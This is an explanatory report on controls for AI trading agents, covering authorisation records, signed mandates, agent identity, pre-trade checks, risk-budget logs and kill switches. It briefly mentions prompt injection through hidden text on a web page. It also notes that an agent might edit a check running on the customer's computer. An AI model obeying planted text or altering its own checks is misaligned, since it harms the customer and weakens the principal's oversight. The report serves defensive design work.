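# Overseeing AI trading agents: authorisation records, risk-budget logs and automatic shutdown

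## AI trading agents and the controls proposed for them

An AI trading agent is software built on an AI model that chooses trades to pursue a goal and can send the orders itself. The model is usually a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, and the goal comes from a principal, the person or firm the agent trades for. In 2026 several brokers and crypto exchanges gave such software access to real customer accounts, in some cases without requiring a person to approve each order. Controls under discussion include written limits on the agents' authority, fixed checks on every order, records that an outsider can verify and a way to stop trading immediately. Most of these controls are older than the agents. The law requires some firms to use some of them, platforms have adopted others by choice, and using them all together is still a proposal.

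### How an agent differs from a trading algorithm

Computers have sent orders to markets for decades. A conventional trading algorithm follows a strategy that somebody wrote and tested beforehand, so its owner can run it against old prices and know fairly exactly what it would have done. An agent receives a goal in ordinary language and decides for itself which data to look up, which holding to sell, how much to sell and when. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, describes three generations of financial automation (algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic) and distinguishes them more by how much of the work the machine takes over than by how sophisticated the model is. Early systems automated one rule or one prediction, while an agent can handle every step from reading the news to placing the order.

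This section and later ones use an invented account that holds $100,000 in twelve exchange-traded funds (ETFs, baskets of securities that trade like a single share), with no borrowing and a daily loss limit of $2,000. An algorithm for this account might move $25,000 into a fund of short-term government bonds whenever the account's volatility over the past twenty days passes a set figure. Anyone who knows the rule can work out in advance what the algorithm will do. A customer might instead tell an AI agent to "lower the risk if markets turn rough". The model then has to decide what counts as rough, which of the twelve funds carries the risk, and whether to sell $5,000 or $50,000, and it may decide differently next week. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) uses a similar instruction to distinguish agents from robo-advisers, earlier services that ask a customer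 a few questions, put the customer into a preset mix of ETFs and rebalance it periodically.

In an example from a legal analysis on Mondaq, an executive tells her software to keep her employer's shares below 25% of a £1 million portfolio, of which they make up £250,000. She then moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio. The shares are now about 31% of what remains, so the software sells, although nobody told it to make that sale. A plain formula would have done the same thing, because whoever controls the inputs of a fixed rule can control the trade. Automated dealing is familiar to lawyers, since British dealing rules once expressly allowed for trading plans that ran on a written formula or a computer program. According to the analysis, the harder case is continuing judgement under a broad mandate, such as an instruction to manage the same shares "prudently". A reviewer can check afterwards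 whether a sale followed from the 25% rule, but has very little against which to check whether it was prudent unless the principal also wrote down some limits.

Zhu and Cai (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a review of public research up to the end of August 2026, call a system autonomous only if it has documented delegated authority. A connection to a broker is not enough. This test is stricter than common usage, but it is useful because it focuses on what somebody has allowed the software to do rather than what it can do.

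### The path of an order

Suppose the agent reads the overnight news and decides to sell $8,000 of the account's emerging-markets fund. The order passes through several steps, and each control belongs at a particular step.

Well before the order exists, the principal can sign an authorisation record, a dated statement of what the agent may do, for whom, within which limits and until when. The principal can also set a risk budget, the amount of loss or exposure that the agent may use over a stated period. In the example, the budget is $2,000 of loss a day, or 2% of the account's starting value. Losses can build up slowly without breaching a daily limit, so a budget may also cap the drawdown, the fall in the account's value from its highest point. An account that rose to $104,000 and has since fallen to $98,000 has a drawdown of $6,000, even if it never lost $2,000 in one day.

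Next the agent gathers data and drafts the order. A control is weakest here, because a limit that exists only in the agent's instructions is more text for the model to weigh, and other text can outweigh it. The most acute form of this problem is prompt injection, in which the agent reads text planted in its source material and treats it as an instruction. The text might be a hidden line on a web page about some thinly traded share. This is the reason for the pre-trade check, a test by fixed rules, outside the AI model, that an order must pass before it goes out. For the $8,000 sale, the rules might test whether the fund is one of the twelve, whether the account holds that much of it, whether the day's loss is still under $2,000 and whether the authorisation has expired, none of which takes judgement. The check's location matters because an agent with access to the principal's own computer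 might be able to edit a check that runs there.

The broker holds the money and passes on the orders, so it can apply checks that the agent cannot bypass. It can confine the agent to a separate account, hold orders until the customer approves them, and run its own checks for order size and obvious errors. The broker is also a natural place for the kill switch, a control that immediately stops an agent's trading when triggered by a person or a rule.

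The broker sends the order to a trading venue, which is an exchange or other market that matches buyers with sellers. Venues can reject orders priced far from the current market and can halt trading in a security. These controls protect the market as a whole, so an $8,000 sale that the principal never wanted will look ordinary and go through.

Last comes settlement, when the securities and the money change hands. For American shares and ETFs this happens one business day after the trade, but the day's gap is no cooling-off period, because the trade binds both sides once the venue has matched it. A kill switch pressed at this point prevents the next order and leaves this one standing. What remains useful is evidence:

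- A transaction receipt is a signed record linking one order to its authorisation, its checks and its outcome.
- A risk-budget log is the running record of each limit, how much of it the agent has used, and every change or breach.
- A digital signature is a code made with a secret key that shows who approved a record and that it has not changed.
- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes.
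- A tamper-evident log is one that reveals any later deletion or alteration, usually with the help of hashes.

Zhu and Cai treat crypto markets separately from shares because crypto trades continuously across scattered venues, and because trades made directly on a blockchain carry their own risks, such as faulty contract code and other parties reordering transactions. Trades made this way can also settle within minutes or less without a broker, so more of the control has to come before the agent signs the transaction.

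### Who uses agents now

Robinhood, an American retail broker, has published the most detail. On 27 May 2026 it began letting customers connect outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to other software. Robinhood (2026) said at the time that an agent could access only the money in a dedicated account, separate from the rest of the customer's portfolio. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reported that agents could buy and sell shares in that account without the customer approving each transaction. The company later extended the service to cryptocurrencies, alongside shares and options, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is HOOD Stock Up 3% Overnight?* (2026).

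On 29 September Robinhood announced agents built into its own app, for customers with no technical knowledge. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the user named the agent, picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and typed requests such as an order for $200 of Ford shares. By default the customer has to approve each trade, though customers can change this setting at any time (Robinhood, 2026). Robinhood also promised "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out repeatedly, including overnight. With approvals on, the agent is close to an adviser who prepares orders for the customer to approve, but it trades on its own if the customer turns approvals off and runs a Loop.

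Other firms offer similar connections. In June 2026 the American crypto exchange Coinbase opened Coinbase for Agents, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a customer's account within limits the customer sets. The News International also lists the German broker Scalable Capital, where the major assistants can analyse portfolios and initiate trades. Roberts adds eToro and Public, whose customers can also connect their own agents through MCP.

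The adoption figures come from Robinhood itself. Reports in July 2026 put the number of agent accounts at nearly 100,000. By late September, Robinhood said, more than 150,000 customers had opened one, about half of one per cent of the roughly 29 million customers that Roberts gives for the company. On the third-quarter earnings call in late October, chief executive Vlad Tenev said that customers held over $250 million in these accounts, according to the Chinese transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That figure needs some caution, because the transcript gives the number of paid subscribers as 5 million in one place and just over 4 million in another. If it is right, the average is about $1,700 per customer, and the invented $100,000 account is about sixty times that size.

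None of this measures trading, since an open account may be empty. Robinhood also reported that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day, which Roberts describes as agents "transacting" that often. The company's wording is broader, because its tools include dozens of sources of market data and a request for a share price would presumably count as a use. Across 150,000 customers, 30 million uses a day is about 200 each, which is plausible for software that keeps checking prices but hard to believe as a count of trades. Robinhood's announcement does not give the number of customers who have switched approvals off, which is the figure that would matter most for oversight.

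The figures don't measure profit either. Zhu and Cai found no public evidence that any general AI method earns lasting returns beyond what its risks would explain, after costs and across different market conditions. One study they cite followed AI-managed household portfolios forward in time and found that they were concentrated and earned no statistically significant excess return. Zhu and Cai add that private systems may do better than the public evidence shows.

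Professional firms, by contrast, seem to have put agents to work on research before trusting them with orders. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) reports that Man Group, a large hedge fund manager, confirmed in 2025 that its AlphaGPT system generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. Gong reports that financial institutions are experimenting with AI for research support, document analysis and surveillance, with autonomous trading only at an early stage, and expects agents to work mainly under human supervision in the near term. Hard numbers are scarce. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) surveyed 20 large financial firms in July and August 2026 and found 30% using agentic AI and another 25% piloting it, but the question covered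 all business operations, not just trading. Oddly, if this pattern holds, investors with risk departments and investment committees still leave placing orders to people, while private customers with neither can already delegate it to agents.

### Where the controls come from, and what the law requires

The proposed package combines existing controls from several fields. The pre-trade check and the kill switch come from the regulation of algorithmic trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look erroneous. European Union standards in force since 2018 require algorithmic trading firms to test their systems and to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Risk budgets come from the loss and exposure limits that trading desks set for their human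 traders. The authorisation record is adapted from signed payment mandates, such as those in Google's Agent Payments Protocol of 2025, in which a shopper signs a statement of what an agent may buy. Receipts and tamper-evident logs rely on signatures and hashes, which computer security has used for decades. Industry frameworks of 2026, including Singapore's SAFR, apply such controls to AI agents.

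An earlier case supports logging changes to a trading system as well as its orders. CFA Institute cites Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025 after a researcher altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight. The case did not involve an AI agent, but it showed weaknesses in controlling who could change the system and in detecting those changes.

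The American and European duties just described apply to brokers and trading firms. Private customers who connect an agent have no comparable duties, and platforms largely decide for themselves which controls to apply to them. The News International describes the emerging standard as caps on order size, blocks on withdrawals, bans on borrowing and approval for the sale of long-term holdings, but does not report how many platforms apply these controls. Signed authorisation records and per-order receipts for trading agents are still only suggestions.

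As of mid-November 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require authorisation records, risk-budget logs and automatic shutdown together. News coverage is weak evidence that no such rule exists, and it could have missed one in a smaller market. In recent weeks, regulators have announced that existing duties apply to agents or promised guidance. Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, reported on 2 November that four regulators in Britain hold organisations responsible for the agents they deploy. The Financial Conduct Authority has also told firms to work out how they will recognise a customer's agent, what consents are in place and what the agent may do, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. An authorisation record would provide this information, but the regulator does not require one. In the United States, Democrats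 on the House Financial Services Committee have written to the SEC's chairman, pressing him for the agency's view of agentic trading at retail brokers, as Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports.

Hong Kong and India may regulate human oversight of AI quite differently. The chief executive of Hong Kong's securities regulator, the SFC, considers human review of every intermediate step unrealistic, The Standard reports, and her agency is drafting principles that keep people accountable for the workflow as a whole. India's market regulator, SEBI, plans guidelines under which no company may rely solely on AI for critical decisions, according to ETV Bharat's *Balancing Tech And Trust* (2026). Whether a firm could run a trading agent with approvals switched off would depend on whether "critical decisions" include individual orders or only the choice of strategy and limits.

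## Recording what the agent is authorised to do

The authorisation record contains most of what every later control needs to check an order against. If the customer never recorded a $20,000 limit on one fund, no check can enforce that limit and no reviewer can show afterwards that the agent exceeded it. Brokers already collect part of this information through account settings and terms of service, but there seems to be no agreed standard for what a single signed record should contain.

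### The fields of the record

ChainIT, a company that sells identity and payment technology, has published a nearly complete list of fields. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a record that names the person granting the authority, the registered agent, the purpose, the permitted counterparties and the types of transaction. It also contains limits on single payments and on totals, the amounts above which a person must approve, the period of validity, any right to pass the authority on, and the conditions for revoking it. The paper describes the company's own product, so it is no neutral standard, but the list carries over to trading with few changes. For the invented account, the record might look like this:

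| Field | Question | Entry for the example account |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Who grants the authority? | The account holder, whose identity the broker has verified |
| Agent and model version | Which software may use it? | One named agent, with its operator and model version |
| Account | Which money may it touch? | One separate account, $100,000 at the start |
| Purpose | What is the trading for? | "Keep these savings spread across the twelve funds and lower the risk if markets turn rough" |
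| Instruments and venues | What may it trade, and where? | Twelve listed ETFs, through one broker, on US exchanges |
| Limits | How far may it go? | No borrowing; at most $20,000 in one fund; 40 orders a day; daily loss limit of $2,000; drawdown limit of $8,000 |
| Approval thresholds | When must a person agree? | Up to $5,000: automatic. Above $5,000 and up to $10,000: the customer approves. Above $10,000: the broker refuses |
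| Start | When does the authority begin? | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | When does it end? | 1 March 2027, after 90 days |
| Right to delegate | May the agent pass it on? | No |
| Revocation | Who can end it early, and how? | The customer or the broker, in the app or by telephone, with effect from the next order |

Some of these entries are short but need careful wording. For example, a holding of $19,500 can grow to $20,500 through a price rise alone. In this record the $20,000 limit applies only to purchases, so the agent may not buy more of that fund but does not have to sell any.

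The approval thresholds apply to each order separately, which leaves a gap. The $8,000 sale from the previous section needs the customer's approval, but two sales of $4,000 do not. With 40 orders of $5,000, the agent could trade $200,000 in a day, twice the value of the account, without asking for approval. A drafter can narrow the gap by applying the thresholds to the day's total orders in each fund.

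Blackburn and colleagues keep the description of the agent in a separate document from the grant of authority, because a program and its permissions change at different times. In a comment to the American standards agency, the identity software company SpruceID (2026) recommended that an agent's identity data also include the chain of delegation back to a responsible legal person. The chain for the example account has one link. In an investment firm, it might run from the firm to a portfolio manager and then to the agent, and each link could have its own limits.

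### Why a key or a login is not enough

Software usually connects to a broker with either an API key, a secret string that the program sends with each request, or a token that the broker issues after the customer logs in. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a static key does not even prove identity, since anyone who copies it can use it, and that it gives broad access to whatever the interface offers. A stranger with a copy of the example customer's key might be able to sell all twelve funds within a minute, and the broker's log would show twelve valid requests.

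Tokens can carry narrower permissions than keys. Robinhood's customers connect outside agents through MCP, a standard that relies on OAuth, the system behind the screen where a user allows an app to read a calendar. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one application connects directly to one service. The first assumption fails when an agent trades for weeks while its owner is away, and the second fails when it hands work to another program. Developers who use OAuth unmodified either let the agent reuse the customer's own token or give it a permanent key with broad permissions. The agent's trades then can't be told apart from the customer's in the log.

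A better token identifies both the customer who delegated authority and the agent that acts, as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends. It records who traded for whom, but not the $20,000 cap. According to NIST, newer extensions to OAuth can put detailed terms into a token, so the technology may be less of an obstacle than the lack of a form on which customers state their terms.

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes the problem as confusing what an agent can do with what it is allowed to do. An auditor of an ordinary account checks whether an authorised account made the transaction. Gong argues that an auditor of agents must also establish which agent acted, under which mandate and with which tools, because one account may host several agents with different limits.

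Developers can also keep the key away from the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent research, describes designs in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request against the grant and carries out the operation itself. A prompt injection can't extract a key that the model never had, although it can still make the model request a bad trade.

### Signing, checking and revoking

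Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets out in detail how a person can sign an agent's authorisation and how a shop or payment firm can check it. AP2 governs purchases, but its *Agent Authorization* notes that the same model could later apply more widely. The protocol uses pairs of keys, in which a secret key makes signatures and a public key lets anyone check them. The procedure, adapted to the example account, would run as follows.

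1. The agent drafts the terms in a fixed, machine-readable format.
2. The broker's app shows them to the customer on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model behind it. The agent therefore cannot alter what the customer sees.
3. The customer approves, and the app signs the record with the customer's secret key. (AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign after obtaining the customer's consent, as long as the agent itself cannot use the provider's key.) The record includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the record cannot use it without the agent's secret key.
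4. To trade, the agent writes a request for one order, such as a sale of $4,000 of the emerging-markets fund, signs it with its own secret key and sends it along with the record.
5. The broker's software checks both signatures and tests the order against every term. Under AP2's rules, a term that the software does not recognise counts as failed. An outdated system that meets a new kind of limit will refuse the order, which is safer than ignoring the limit.
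6. The broker returns a signed receipt, whether it accepted the order or refused it.

A trading mandate lasts much longer than a shopping mandate. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. Under the protocol's rules, an agent may attempt a second purchase on the same approval only if the first attempt failed. The example trading record, by contrast, covers about 60 trading days and up to 2,400 orders. The broker should therefore keep running totals of orders placed and losses made, because an agent that keeps its own count can get it wrong. Blackburn and colleagues add that a system should reserve part of a limit before it approves a transaction. Otherwise, two orders that arrive together can each be approved against the same remaining amount.

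AP2's procedure also has no step for withdrawing a mandate early, which matters much more over 90 days than for an hour's shopping. Blackburn and colleagues leave the signed record unchanged and store its current status separately. The broker checks the status each time it relies on the record, and riskier transactions require a more recent status. If the broker refreshes its copy of the status every 15 minutes and the customer revokes the authority at 10:00, the agent could keep trading until 10:15, long enough to place all 40 of the day's orders. The example record avoids this by making revocation effective from the next order, so the broker must check the live status before each one.

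The record should state whether revoking the agent's authority also cancels orders that no venue has matched yet. Preventing an agent from creating future orders is different from cancelling one that the broker already has, according to the legal analysis on Mondaq.

Delegation complicates revocation further. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that revokes individual links in a network of delegations. An agent that several others share keeps its access as long as one independent link to it remains valid. If a customer lets two agents use the same helper and then revokes one of them, the helper keeps working for the other. The customer may want this, but few people would expect it from a button marked "revoke". The example record forbids delegation, and AP2's current specification does not cover delegation between agents.

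### Broker settings, signed mandates and limited wallet keys

Customers of Robinhood and its competitors rely on broker settings, typically a separate account and a switch for approvals. These settings are better at controlling an agent than at proving what it was authorised to do. They are stored in the broker's own database, the customer may have changed the approval setting several times, and an outsider cannot verify which settings applied when a disputed order went through. Contracts provide some of the missing evidence. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, advises trading firms to establish what a client's agent can and cannot do, and under what conditions. Carolan also considers the wording of terms and FAQs vital for protecting firms from later claims. Customers also benefit from clear wording, and would also want a copy that the firm cannot revise alone.

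Signed mandates provide that copy. AP2 has two kinds. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay. Either can be open, so that the user signs constraints, such as a budget and the allowed means of payment, and the agent fills in the details later. Older descriptions use different names. In PayPal's, for instance, the user approves a budget, product categories or timing in advance with an Intent Mandate.

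None of these constraints covers a drawdown. Developers can add new ones by publishing a name, a data format and a method of evaluation, so trading mandates would be possible if brokers agreed on how to calculate each limit. The signature blocks an order only if the receiving party checks it and refuses orders that fail the check. Eco, a company that writes about the protocol for its customers, adds that AP2 does not attest the agent's identity and says that a separate Visa protocol does this.

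Crypto wallets can enforce terms without a broker. Normally whoever has a wallet's private key controls everything in it, which Gong considers a poor fit for agents. Newer wallets can issue a limited key with a spending cap, an expiry date, a list of approved assets and counterparties, and a way to revoke it in an emergency. The wallet's own code applies these limits, so they hold even if the software running the agent misbehaves. However, rules on a blockchain can be rigid and costly, and they can expose policies that an institution wants to keep private.

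If the example account held crypto tokens instead of ETFs, its wallet could easily enforce the list of twelve assets, the $10,000 maximum order and the expiry date. The daily loss limit would be harder to enforce, because the wallet would need a reliable source of prices to detect a $2,000 loss. For an ordinary brokerage account, the best arrangement is probably a signed record whose terms the broker copies into its own settings, so that the settings enforce the terms and the signature proves what they were.

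### Identity standards and "know your agent"

The broker also needs to know that the program presenting a record is the one named in it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens, built on OAuth and a related login standard. An ID token identifies the person, as in everyday logins. An agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The person then signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can contain the scope of the agent's authority, an expiry time and an address where a service can check for revocation.

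Their legal argument for showing the limits to outsiders is based on apparent authority, the doctrine that a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable third party believed the agent had permission to perform, even if the principal never gave it. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain. But a customer who tells only the agent about the $5,000 threshold takes a risk, because the broker may be entitled to assume that a $50,000 order is authorised. A limit that the broker has seen and accepted is much harder to dispute.

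Official standards are at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mainly asked for advice in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper that NIST published in February. Their questions included what information an agent's identity should contain, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The proposed project focuses on agents inside organisations, with possible uses in office work, security and software development, and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for later. A retail customer's agent is external to the broker, so the first results may help investment firms more than retail brokers.

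Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. As of November 2026, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of those comments and an invitation to send more, but no practical guide. NIST acknowledges in its own post that consumer agents are the harder case. A company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may not recognise it as an agent if the customer has given it a password.

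"Know your agent" is a proposed counterpart to the "know your customer" checks that banks make when they open an account. Carolan takes the idea from a paper on payments co-written by the head of innovation at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. A firm using the framework would ask whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how its authority is documented, what records exist of its actions and where liability lies. A broker that holds the example record can answer the first three questions. To show what the agent did, it needs receipts and logs that reveal tampering. Carolan thinks liability will probably be the difficult question, and a better form will not settle it.

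### Mandates that cannot become rules

Suppose the customer had signed only the purpose, to "lower the risk if markets turn rough", or an instruction to manage an exposure "prudently". South and colleagues conclude that such ordinary language is too ambiguous to serve as a control by itself. They suggest that a language model translate the customer's words into machine-readable rules for the customer to correct and approve, and that conventional software enforce them. They would start with rules about resources, such as which accounts and data an agent may use, because software can list resources completely, which is much harder to do for tasks.

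The translation can fail without anyone noticing. A model might interpret "rough" as twenty-day volatility rising above some figure, and a customer who doesn't understand volatility might approve the rule because it looks precise. But markets can fall sharply in a morning, before a twenty-day measure has risen much. South and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers can miss subtle errors and that a prompt injection could produce broader rules than the customer intended. They leave the reliability of such translations to future work.

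Fixed limits reduce the damage from poor judgement but still leave a lot of room for it. Suppose the example account starts with equal amounts in all twelve funds. In a falling market, the agent could sell seven of them and put $20,000 into each of the five most volatile. This would take about 29 orders, none above $5,000, so all of them would pass without a request for the customer's approval. Few people would call the result prudent. A reviewer could see this afterwards by comparing the trades with the stated purpose, which is a good reason to record that purpose in the customer's own words rather than the model's paraphrase. Gong similarly reserves fixed rules for questions such as whether an amount is under a cap, and would handle judgement with signed logs, alarm thresholds and referral to a person.

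Precise rules have a different weakness, which is that a person can trigger a trade by changing an input. In the earlier Mondaq example, an executive's transfer of cash triggered a sale of her employer's shares. If she moved the cash because she had learned that next week's results would be bad, then according to the analysis she may have used inside information by manipulating the input, even though she gave no order to sell.

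Having set the rule months earlier may not protect her. British law makes some allowance for trades that fulfil a genuine obligation from an earlier order or agreement, but an instruction that she can change or withdraw at any time may not create one. Insider dealing law conflicts with good oversight here, because the example customer should be able to revoke the agent's authority at any moment, whereas an insider is legally safer the less she can interfere. The American rule on pre-arranged trading, Rule 10b5-1, can allow someone without inside information to decide on the trades, provided the insider keeps no influence over whether, when or how they happen.

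A record for employee shares therefore needs extra fields stating which accounts count as the portfolio, who may move money between them, and what information can reach the agent. Controlling that information is hard because a chief financial officer's work assistant and private trading agent may share memory, logins or stored data even if they are separate products.

An ordinary withdrawal can also appear to breach a drawdown limit. If the example customer withdraws $10,000 to buy a car, a naive calculation counts the withdrawal as a $10,000 fall from the account's highest point, which exceeds the $8,000 limit even though no fund has lost value. The record should specify that deposits and withdrawals do not count as gains or losses.

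### When the record is valid and the trade is wrong

An authorisation record can remain in force after circumstances have changed. The customer may need the $100,000 for a house in January, while the record allows the agent to keep buying funds until March. In a firm, the manager who signed the record may have left. Blackburn and colleagues warn that an agent can still produce a valid signature after its sponsor's authority has changed. A shorter expiry would help up to a point, but NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests begin to click "allow" without reading. A record that needed renewing every morning would probably be signed with little thought. The 90-day limit in the example is a compromise and isn't based on a study.

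The model can also change while the agent's name and key stay the same. The signature still verifies, but the new model may interpret "a rough market" differently. If the record names the model version, a new version needs a new signature. The change is hard to detect, however, because a broker that connects to an outside agent sees its requests and tokens but usually has to rely on the operator to say which model produced them. Providers also update models often, and customers who have to sign again after every small revision will be tempted to write something vague in the version field.

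These checks don't catch ordinary mistakes either. If the agent misreads a report about a single country and sells $4,900 of the emerging-markets fund, the order still passes, because the registered agent is running the recorded model, the customer's signature is genuine, the fund is on the list, and the order is small enough to need no approval. Gong observes that an authorised agent can still be manipulated, and that an agent can do harm by following a poor rule. In the example record, the terms that still offer some protection are the $2,000 daily loss limit and the $8,000 drawdown limit, because they depend on how much the account has lost, regardless of why the agent traded.

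## Setting a risk budget and logging its use

The $2,000 daily loss limit and the $8,000 drawdown limit count only losses that have already happened. By noon, an agent might have lost $900, hold funds that could fall further and have purchases pending. A risk budget counts all three against the $2,000, so the broker can refuse an order before it loses money. The version described here is a suggestion, not a legal duty.

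### The main limits and their gaps

| Limit | Example account | What it restrains | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | $10,000 | A single large mistake, such as an extra zero | Many small orders add up to a large position |
| Position size | $20,000 in one fund | Dependence on one fund | Several funds hold the same shares and fall together |
| Borrowing | None | Losses larger than the account | Some contracts create exposure without a loan |
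| Order rate | 40 a day | A program stuck in a loop | A few large orders do the damage |
| Daily loss | $2,000 | One bad day | The account loses $1,900 a day for several days |
| Drawdown | $8,000 | Losses that build up slowly | The account holds positions that could lose far more tomorrow |
| Value at risk | Not set | Losses on ordinary bad days | The rare worst days are ruinous |
| Expected shortfall | Not set | Average losses on the worst days | The next crisis is worse than any in the data |

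Trading costs can add up without breaching any limit in the example account. If each $5,000 order costs 0.05% of its value, 40 orders a day cost $100, or $6,000 over 60 trading days. The agent could spend that much buying and selling the same fund without losing $2,000 in a day or reaching an $8,000 drawdown. Zhu and Cai cite research showing that costs fall most heavily on strategies that trade often, so a cap on the total value traded each day would be a sensible addition.

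Drawdown, value at risk and expected shortfall need exact definitions. Let V(t) be the account's value at time t, after removing the effect of deposits and withdrawals. Then:

Drawdown at time t = (highest value of V up to time t) − V(t)

Value at risk (VaR) describes a possible future loss. Let L be the loss over the next day, with a gain counting as a negative loss, and let α be a confidence level such as 95%. VaR is the smallest amount x for which the probability of losing x or less is at least α:

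VaR(α) = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst part of the distribution, beyond the chosen confidence level:

ES(α) = (1 / (1 − α)) × ∫ VaR(u) du, integrated from u = α to u = 1

A common way to estimate both is to apply past price changes to today's holdings. Suppose that on the six worst of the past 100 trading days, today's holdings would have lost $5,000, $2,800, $1,900, $1,500, $1,300 and $1,200. The 95% VaR is $1,200, because the loss would have exceeded $1,200 on only five of the 100 days. The 95% ES is the average of those five losses, or $2,500. If the worst day had cost $15,000 instead of $5,000, VaR would still be $1,200, but ES would rise to $4,500.

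VaR is a poor limit for software that searches for the best return a rule allows. A position that gains $200 on 97 days out of 100 and loses $5,000 on the other three has a 95% VaR of minus $200, so a VaR limit would treat it as free of risk. Its 95% ES is $2,920. Selling options, contracts that pay the buyer when a price moves far enough, can produce this pattern. An agent that ranks trades by return, with VaR as its only constraint, can end up with such positions without any bad intent. ES is a better limit here, although the estimate in this example uses only the five worst days.

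### Counting positions and waiting orders

For the daily budget, a simpler calculation will do. It replaces the probability estimate with a fixed assumption about how far prices might fall, called a stress:

Budget used = loss so far + stressed loss on positions + stressed loss on orders still waiting

Suppose the stress is a 3% fall in every fund. The agent has sold most of the account's holdings during the morning and has lost $900 since the previous close. The account now holds cash and $20,000 in funds, which would lose $600 in a 3% fall. The agent also has two waiting orders to buy $5,000 of funds each if prices dip slightly. If both go through, the new holdings could lose another $300. The agent has therefore used $1,800 of its budget, leaving $200.

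| | Waiting orders counted | Waiting orders ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Loss so far | $900 | $900 |
| Stressed loss on positions | $600 | $600 |
| Stressed loss on waiting orders | $300 | – |
| Budget that appears free | $200 | $500 |
| Further $5,000 purchases that pass | 1 | 3 |
| Actual use afterwards | $1,950 | $2,250 |

Each further $5,000 purchase uses $150, so the remaining $200 allows only one more. If the broker's software ignored waiting orders, it would show $500 free and approve three more purchases, bringing total use to $2,250. That total assumes the new orders fill at once and so count as positions. If they waited too, the software would not count them, and the agent could keep buying until it ran out of cash in the account or reached the limit of 40 orders a day.

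In the formula, "loss so far" has to include falls in the value of funds the agent still holds. Otherwise, the agent could stay within budget by not selling funds that have lost value. A morning profit should not enlarge the budget, since the customer agreed to risk only $2,000. A pending sale should not free any budget until it fills, because it may never fill. The check should still allow sales when the budget has run out, because blocking them would keep the customer in positions that are losing money.

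Adding the stressed losses together assumes that all the funds fall at once, which is a harsh assumption for a mixed portfolio. With $100,000 spread across the twelve funds, a 3% stress gives a loss of $3,000, so the account would exceed its budget before the agent made any trades. Under this rule, the account could hold no more than about $66,700 in funds. The customer can accept that limit, raise the budget, or set a different stress for each kind of fund. With a stress of 0.5% for short-term government bonds and 3% for shares, an account with $60,000 in bond funds and $40,000 in share funds would use $1,500 of its budget.

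Budget use can also rise without a new order. If prices fall 3% in the example, the loss so far becomes $1,500 and the remaining $19,400 of funds could lose another $582. With $300 still reserved for the waiting orders, total use is $2,382. The account has not reached its $2,000 loss limit, but another fall of the same size could take it there. Cancelling the waiting orders frees $300 of the $382 excess, and selling about $2,750 of funds frees the rest. The authorisation record should state whether the agent must make that sale or may just stop buying.

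The budget keeps the day's loss under $2,000 only if prices fall no further than in the stress scenario. After the one extra purchase, with all its orders filled, the account would hold $35,000 in funds. A 5% fall would then cost $1,750, bringing the day's loss to $2,650 with the $900 lost earlier.

### Reserving budget before an order goes out

Reserving budget before an order goes out prevents the double approval that Blackburn and colleagues warn of. With $200 free, two $5,000 purchases tested at the same moment would otherwise both pass and take total use to $2,100. A safe sequence for the $5,000 purchase would be:

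1. The broker's software calculates the order's stressed loss, $150.
2. It compares this with the free budget and reserves the $150, in a single operation that no other order can interrupt.
3. It sends the order to the venue.
4. As the order fills, the software moves the reservation from waiting orders to positions. If $2,000 of the $5,000 fills, $60 moves and $90 stays reserved.
5. If the order expires, or the venue rejects or cancels it, the software releases whatever has not filled.

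Most of the difficulty is in releasing reserved budget. A request to cancel can reach the venue just after the order has filled, so the software should free the budget only when the venue confirms the cancellation. It should also recognise duplicate confirmations, or two copies of the same message would free $300 for an order that had reserved $150. If the connection fails just after the broker sends an order, the broker can't tell whether the venue received it, and the reservation should stay until the broker has checked with the venue. Under these rules, the software will sometimes refuse a trade that would have been within budget, but that is usually a less serious mistake than letting an agent spend the same $150 twice.

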